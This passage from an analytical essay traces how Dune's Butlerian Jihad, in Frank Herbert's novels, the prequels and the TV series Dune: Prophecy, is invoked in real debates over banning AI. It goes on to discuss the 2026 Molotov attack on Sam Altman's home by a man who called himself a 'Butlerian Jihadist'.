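The glossary's mention of "conscious robots" is awkward for Branwen, who quotes the entry twice without comment although he annotates the passages on either side of it. Erasmus easily fits the phrase. Omnius is a network, not a robot, but the entry also lists "thinking machines", which would cover him. The entry names what the crusaders destroyed but does not suggest that the machines ruled, so it is compatible with Omnius without being evidence for him.

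Leto's remark about a "machine-attitude" doesn't rule out Omnius either. The 2002 novel has both the attitude and the machines, since its Old Empire falls because people have let machines do their thinking. But Leto has ancestral memories of the war, and if a machine had held most of the human race in slavery for a thousand years, he would hardly leave that out and explain the war by saying that humans had set machines to usurp their judgment.

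No sentence in the original novels strictly excludes a machine ruler, so the prequels don't contradict them outright. The charge that the prequels changed the subject is much stronger. In *Without Me You're Nothing*, Frank Herbert wrote that the fault lies not in our tools but in "how we use those tools and the beliefs we invest in them". The Titans fit that view, but Omnius largely doesn't, even though a human programmer gave him his ambition. Only the unpublished papers could settle whether Frank Herbert ever privately considered a character like Omnius.

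"Stock plot" fairly describes the war between Omnius and the League, but it fits the novel as a whole less well, because the Titans' loss of their own empire and the League's dependence on slaves are more unusual. Anderson might dispute the charge altogether, since he told White that the *Terminator* films had borrowed heavily from ideas in the Dune books.

### *Dune: Prophecy*

Television may have settled the dispute for most of the audience. *Dune: Prophecy*, an HBO series that began in November 2024, draws on *Sisterhood of Dune*, a 2012 prequel that Kirkus Reviews called "another entry in the latter-day Dune saga". The first episode opens with huge robots firing beams of energy at fleeing soldiers. The narrator, Valya Harkonnen, explains that humans rose up against the thinking machines that had enslaved them. The story then moves to 116 years after the war, when the guests at a young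 prince's betrothal scream at the sight of his toy robot lizard.

Jeff Spry's *What was the War of the Thinking Machines in 'Dune: Prophecy'?* traces the war to the 2002 novel and contrasts it with Frank Herbert's version, in which reliance on machines tempted some people to dominate others. The article opens with the Reverend Mother's line about "other men with machines", below a picture of a killer robot.

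In *Dune Finally Reveals Its Infamous AI Overlords*, Ryan Britt says that no live-action adaptation had shown these machines before, and that the prequels' crusade against AI is largely absent from the original novels. Yet his article opens by saying that Frank Herbert hinted in 1963 at a past in which humans fought "for survival against advanced AI", which suggests that even a writer who knows the difference can read the prequels' war back into *Dune*.

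## The Butlerian Jihad in arguments about AI

Essayists who bring the Butlerian Jihad into arguments about AI seldom mention Omnius and mostly cite Frank Herbert, though not all of them have his account in mind. Plough's *Maniacal Visions* describes the war behind *Dune* as one between man and machines that "endeavored to replace humanity". Frank Herbert did write that man may not be replaced, but he never wrote that the machines were trying to do it; machines with ambitions of their own belong to the 2002 novel.

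### Calls for a ban or a boycott

In June 2021, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel made an early call for a real Jihad in his essay "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI". He proposed to ban AI research by treating it like the creation of human-animal hybrids. His target was strong AI, meaning machines with general, humanlike minds, which he called "immoral in and of itself". He asked what anyone would do with it except keep robotic slaves. When a reader of his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, wrote that even a well-behaved AI would be a "final departure from the human", Hoel replied that this was almost exactly how he felt.

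Hoel objects to the machine's existence, regardless of what it does or who owns it, so his position is closer to the commandment than to either story of the war. His readers still disagreed about the story. One remembered a "long drawn out war against the AIs" in *Dune*, while another insisted that the war against evil robots occurs only in Brian Herbert's "execrable" novels.

The journalist Michael Cuenco worries more about jobs. In Compact's *We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I.* (2023), he wanted an indefinite ban instead of the six-month moratorium that Elon Musk and others had just proposed. He hoped it would bring about a "new class truce" among everyone who stands to lose from AI. He chose the word "jihad" for the passion he expected AI to arouse, although he had in mind a "peaceful, pre-emptive reformation".

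Cuenco draws on Frank Herbert, including Leto's complaint about a machine-attitude, and is encouraged by what followed the war. He says that the Mentats and the Spacing Guild extended human abilities once thinking machines were gone, and that a real ban might likewise revive respect for human thought. DiTommaso's account of the same schools is less encouraging, because in it feudal rank decides who gets trained.

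Settecase (2024) answers the title question of *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?* with a yes, qualified by "(Kind Of)". He wants people to shun generative AI, which produces text and pictures. He says films portray conscious machines with general intelligence as the threat, but unconscious, specialised software is doing the damage now. He illustrates the point with a screenshot of a generative AI's definition of generative AI, so he was evidently still using the technology himself.

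He too relies on Frank Herbert, and concludes from the Reverend Mother's speech that we should fear evil machines less than evil humans who use machines to control others. This conclusion fits awkwardly with a boycott. People who give up chatbots may protect their own habits of mind, but the owners still have the machines, unless enough customers leave to make them unprofitable.

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching), and some people online joked that he had declared the Jihad. Charles McBryde reported in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun* (2026) that users of Instagram and X treated the 42-page letter as an anti-AI manifesto. A reader quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten noticed many jokes about the Jihad and the Orange Catholic Bible, the scripture that contains Frank Herbert's commandment, and added that the Pope,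 a seventy-year-old mathematics graduate from Chicago, had almost certainly read *Dune*. He may well have, but his readers' jokes are not evidence that he wants a ban.

### Owners and dependence

McBryde thinks the people sharing the joke have misread Frank Herbert, and that the mistake matters politically. He dismisses Brian Herbert as a "literary failson" and uses only the original novels. In his reading, the Jihad was a war on "technocracy, not technology", aimed at people who used machines to dominate others. But he does not much admire the Jihad. His main quotation comes from the Reverend Mother, whose order benefits from the feudal Imperium, and he reads Odrade's remark about mob motivation as a warning against moral panic.

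He is right about who did the enslaving, at least according to the Reverend Mother. But his claim that the target was "never the tools, but the craftsmen" goes too far, given Leto's remark about the machines and the glossary's mention of conscious robots.

*Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026) opens with the same line about other men with machines and applies it to the present. Duncan, a software engineer, fears cheap AI-assisted hacking of the systems that control power and water supplies, some of which still use an unencrypted communication protocol from 1979. He also fears that a handful of companies will use public alarm about AI to lock everyone else out of the technology. He considers extinction by a superintelligence catastrophic but improbable, like a planet-killing asteroid. He calls estimates of its likelihood "vibes with a percent sign" because they have no base rate behind them.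 One such estimate, from Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, is more than one in ten within a decade.

The complaint about base rates is fair, but it applies equally to Duncan's own word "improbable". Astronomers can say that a planet-killing asteroid is unlikely because they have tracked the large ones and geologists have dated the craters, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Duncan has a better argument about the people who give the warnings. He grants that they predicted early that AI would become powerful, but plenty of people in 1995 predicted that the internet would be enormous and were wrong about what it would do to democracy.

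The disagreement about owners affects whether it seems safer for only a few companies to control AI. Hoel told a reader that only the largest technology companies would have the computing power and expertise to build strong AI, and he found this encouraging because a government can regulate a few companies. Duncan finds the same concentration alarming. Wider access to AI offers some protection if the danger comes from its owners, but makes things worse if it comes from the machines themselves.

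In 2014 Elon Musk praised Frank Herbert on Twitter as someone who "advocates placing limits on machine intelligence", and he later started building advanced AI himself.

Other readers of Frank Herbert think the danger is dependence, which would remain even if every machine had a well-meaning owner. On this view, a forklift is harmless because it does what no human body could, while a computer that plans an economy takes over a job people ought to do themselves. People who stop using their judgement will be helpless when something unexpected eventually happens. This reading explains why the ban in *Dune* extends to calculating devices that nobody expects to revolt.

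The Imperium is a weak example for anyone who wants to ban thinking machines, since it gave up computers and came to depend on a drug from a single planet. A defender of the ban can answer that in the later novels, humans become capable enough to scatter across the universe, where no single disaster can reach them all, although they need several thousand years of Leto's tyranny to do so.

### The scope and cost of a ban

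Hoel wanted companies to show, before they made an AI, that it was specialised, that it was not conscious in the way humans are and that it "can't pass certain general tests". A science fiction writer objected in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"* (2021) that a company can only find out whether a system passes a test by building it first. If it passes, the company has already made a forbidden AI and must decide whether to destroy it. Developers could reduce this risk by testing smaller versions along the way, but a later version could still pass unexpectedly, which would defeat the purpose of the ban. There is also no known way to test for consciousness.

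The same writer estimated how many lives could be lost if AI research stopped. Road accidents killed about 1.35 million people in 2016, and if self-driving cars prevented only a tenth of such deaths, they would save 135,000 lives a year. Hoel could reply that his ban would not cover a car's specialised software. But one of his own readers pointed out that work on self-driving cars and language models supplies the parts from which someone could later assemble strong AI. A ban that allowed such work would therefore be easy to get around, while a broader ban would give up the lives that self-driving cars could save.

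Another reader suggested waiting a few centuries, since the benefits of AI will still be available then. That is true, but people who die in road accidents before then will not receive those benefits.

The science fiction writer also expected North Korea to ignore any treaty and carry on. Hoel pointed out that states have got rid of most of their nuclear warheads since the Cold War, and that no major state has a biological weapons programme, although any of them could easily have one. The biological weapons precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Biological weapons are also easier to give up than AI, which has paying customers. Still, a treaty that some states break can reduce the number of programmes, and Hoel needs only to show that a ban would do some good.

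Cuenco drafted a more detailed scheme. National codes would govern automation in each industry, and Congress or its equivalent would find them hard to loosen. The more general, generative and humanlike a system was, the more the codes would restrict it. He would permit existing data analysis, specialised AI in laboratories and factories, and enough military AI to keep up with rivals such as China.

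The military exception matters most to anyone who takes the Reverend Mother's warning seriously, because it lets a government keep machines that its citizens are forbidden to have. Cuenco answers that Washington and Beijing would both fear a malfunction, and would probably limit their military systems to narrow tasks and police each other, much as the great powers have done with nuclear weapons. These limits might make the machines safer for the two governments without doing much for the people they govern.

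Cuenco concedes that a ban might lower productivity, but thinks mass unemployment and a loss of meaning would be worse. Pethokoukis (2026) takes the opposite view in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'*. He argues that growth in the United States has been slow for two decades, and that when the economy hardly grows, people conclude that someone else's gain must be their loss. He regards AI as the best hope of changing this. Both men worry about public anger, which Cuenco expects AI to cause and Pethokoukis expects it to relieve.

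Pethokoukis sees Frank Herbert's commandment in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Yet he also says that AI can speed up the economy without becoming more intelligent than people. If so, a ban on superintelligence alone would hold back growth less than he fears. But the bill would also pause advanced AI development, as Reason magazine reported in November 2026, and his objection applies fully to that pause.

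### Holy war and the attack on Sam Altman's home

In Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, James Poulos, the outlet's editor at large, objects to the war itself on religious grounds. After he published his book *Human Forever* in 2021, people kept asking him when the real Jihad would start, and some assumed he was in favour. He argues that people who believe they are fighting for their existence come to regard any means as holy, and that five centuries of Western wars show where that leads. He would rather people pressed the "off" button willingly and attended to their own souls.

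Poulos opposes unrestricted AI. He quotes Meta's chief AI scientist, who argued that society progressed despite the religious conflicts caused by the printing press, and calls this a terrible argument for letting AI developers do as they like.

His version of the war begins much like Frank Herbert's, with the makers of decision-making machines becoming a ruling class. The detail he considers most important, that humans had to irradiate Earth to beat the machines, matches the 2002 novel. The novel helps his case more than he realises, because the bombing in it also kills the humans on Earth and doesn't end the war.

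The obvious difficulty with the "off" button is that most people control only their own, so someone who loses a job to an employer's AI cannot switch it off. But Poulos does not rule out force altogether. He recommends Ivan Ilyin, a Russian exile who wrote about resisting evil by force and demanded painful self-examination from anyone called on to defend the innocent. Poulos refuses to accept, however, that calling a war holy settles whether force is justified.

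These worries became less abstract on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set fire to an exterior gate and injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he had tried to break in while holding a jug of kerosene. Prosecutors allege that he told security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that prosecutors also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

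The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists several other felonies among the state charges, and he also faces federal explosives and firearms charges. Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty in state court in May to attempted murder and attempted arson. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and has since said he was suffering from acute psychosis.

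In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and were considering whether anyone had helped him. On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No court had yet decided whether he did what prosecutors allege.

Moreno-Gama had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. According to Pethokoukis, he also used the name in writings that warned of human extinction. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him on its server and condemned the attack. He had also taken part in a forum of another group, Stop AI. McBryde reports that both groups stressed their commitment to nonviolence.

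The username shows that he knew the phrase and thought it suited him. It does not show which version of the war he had in mind or that the phrase led him to act, since people often choose such names to express opinions they already hold. If his lawyer is right, illness may explain far more about his actions than the phrase does. His reported fear of extinction is closer to the threat from Omnius than to the Reverend Mother's account of men using machines to enslave others, but many people who have never read a Dune book also fear extinction.

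McBryde winced when he read about the username, because he had predicted that the phrase would enter politics and lead to violence. There are other signs that some people mean the phrase literally. The AI critic Émile P. Torres predicted on X that crowds would fight a "posthuman elite" in a "bloody-if-need-be Butlerian jihad". Bill Weinberg welcomes protests against AI, but according to the notes for his CounterVortex podcast episode *Whither the Butlerian Jihad?* (2026), other responses have descended into "counter-productive adventurism".

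However, many people use the phrase as a joke, and the pro-ban campaigners quoted here want laws or boycotts. People had been using it for years before anyone firebombed Altman's gate. The case of one defendant whose state of mind is disputed is very weak evidence that the phrase causes violence, though it doesn't show that the phrase is harmless either.

McBryde hopes that a better reading of Frank Herbert will stop vigilantes from using the phrase as a licence, but it might not. People who think the enemy is the machine can settle for smashing computers, but a war on the "craftsmen" is a war on people, and so is Torres's. McBryde could fairly answer that he means a system of domination and that he treats the mob as part of the warning, but people who repeat a slogan rarely include that much explanation.

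### Fiction as evidence

Poulos also asks how a jihad in an imaginary universe where Christ never existed could give anyone trustworthy spiritual guidance. Readers who don't share his faith can object more simply that Frank Herbert, and later Brian Herbert and Anderson, decided how their versions of the war ended, so neither outcome is evidence about real machines.

Samuel Butler's part in the story is a further reason for caution. An essay in The Montreal Review describes *Erewhon* as a satire, says that "little in the book is as it seems", and suggests that Butler would have been amused to find his name on a ban on thinking machines. It adds that readers who come across his chapters on machines out of context can be excused for taking them at face value.

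Cuenco relies most on the fiction when he treats the Mentats and navigators as a sign of what people could achieve without AI. He admits that they depend on "fantastical chemical stimulants", which weakens the comparison. A ban might encourage people to think harder, but evidence for that would have to come from schools and workplaces.

Pethokoukis complains that pessimists took their script from *Dune*, but he recommends another from fiction, Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. In them, the mathematician Hari Seldon has calculated how a galactic civilisation can recover from its collapse, and his followers must keep their nerve through each crisis and let his plan work. The plan works because Asimov wrote it that way, and nobody has done the equivalent calculation for AI. Pethokoukis also suspects that the *Terminator* films have influenced American opinion. He cites a *Politico* poll from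 September 2026 that found 63 per cent of Americans thought AI could one day destroy humanity, but that figure doesn't show where they got the idea.

The best defence of these writers is that few of their arguments depend on the novels as evidence. Hoel's objection to robotic slaves and Duncan's worry about companies that shut out competitors would be just as strong if Frank Herbert had never written *Dune*, though the Reverend Mother's line makes Duncan's worry more memorable. One of Hoel's readers did base a prediction on the plot. People in *Dune* banned thinking machines only after a terrible war, and the reader argued that real people will probably also wait until the danger is plain. The prediction may be right, but the treaty against biological weapons is a better test of it, because real governments had to decide whether to sign.
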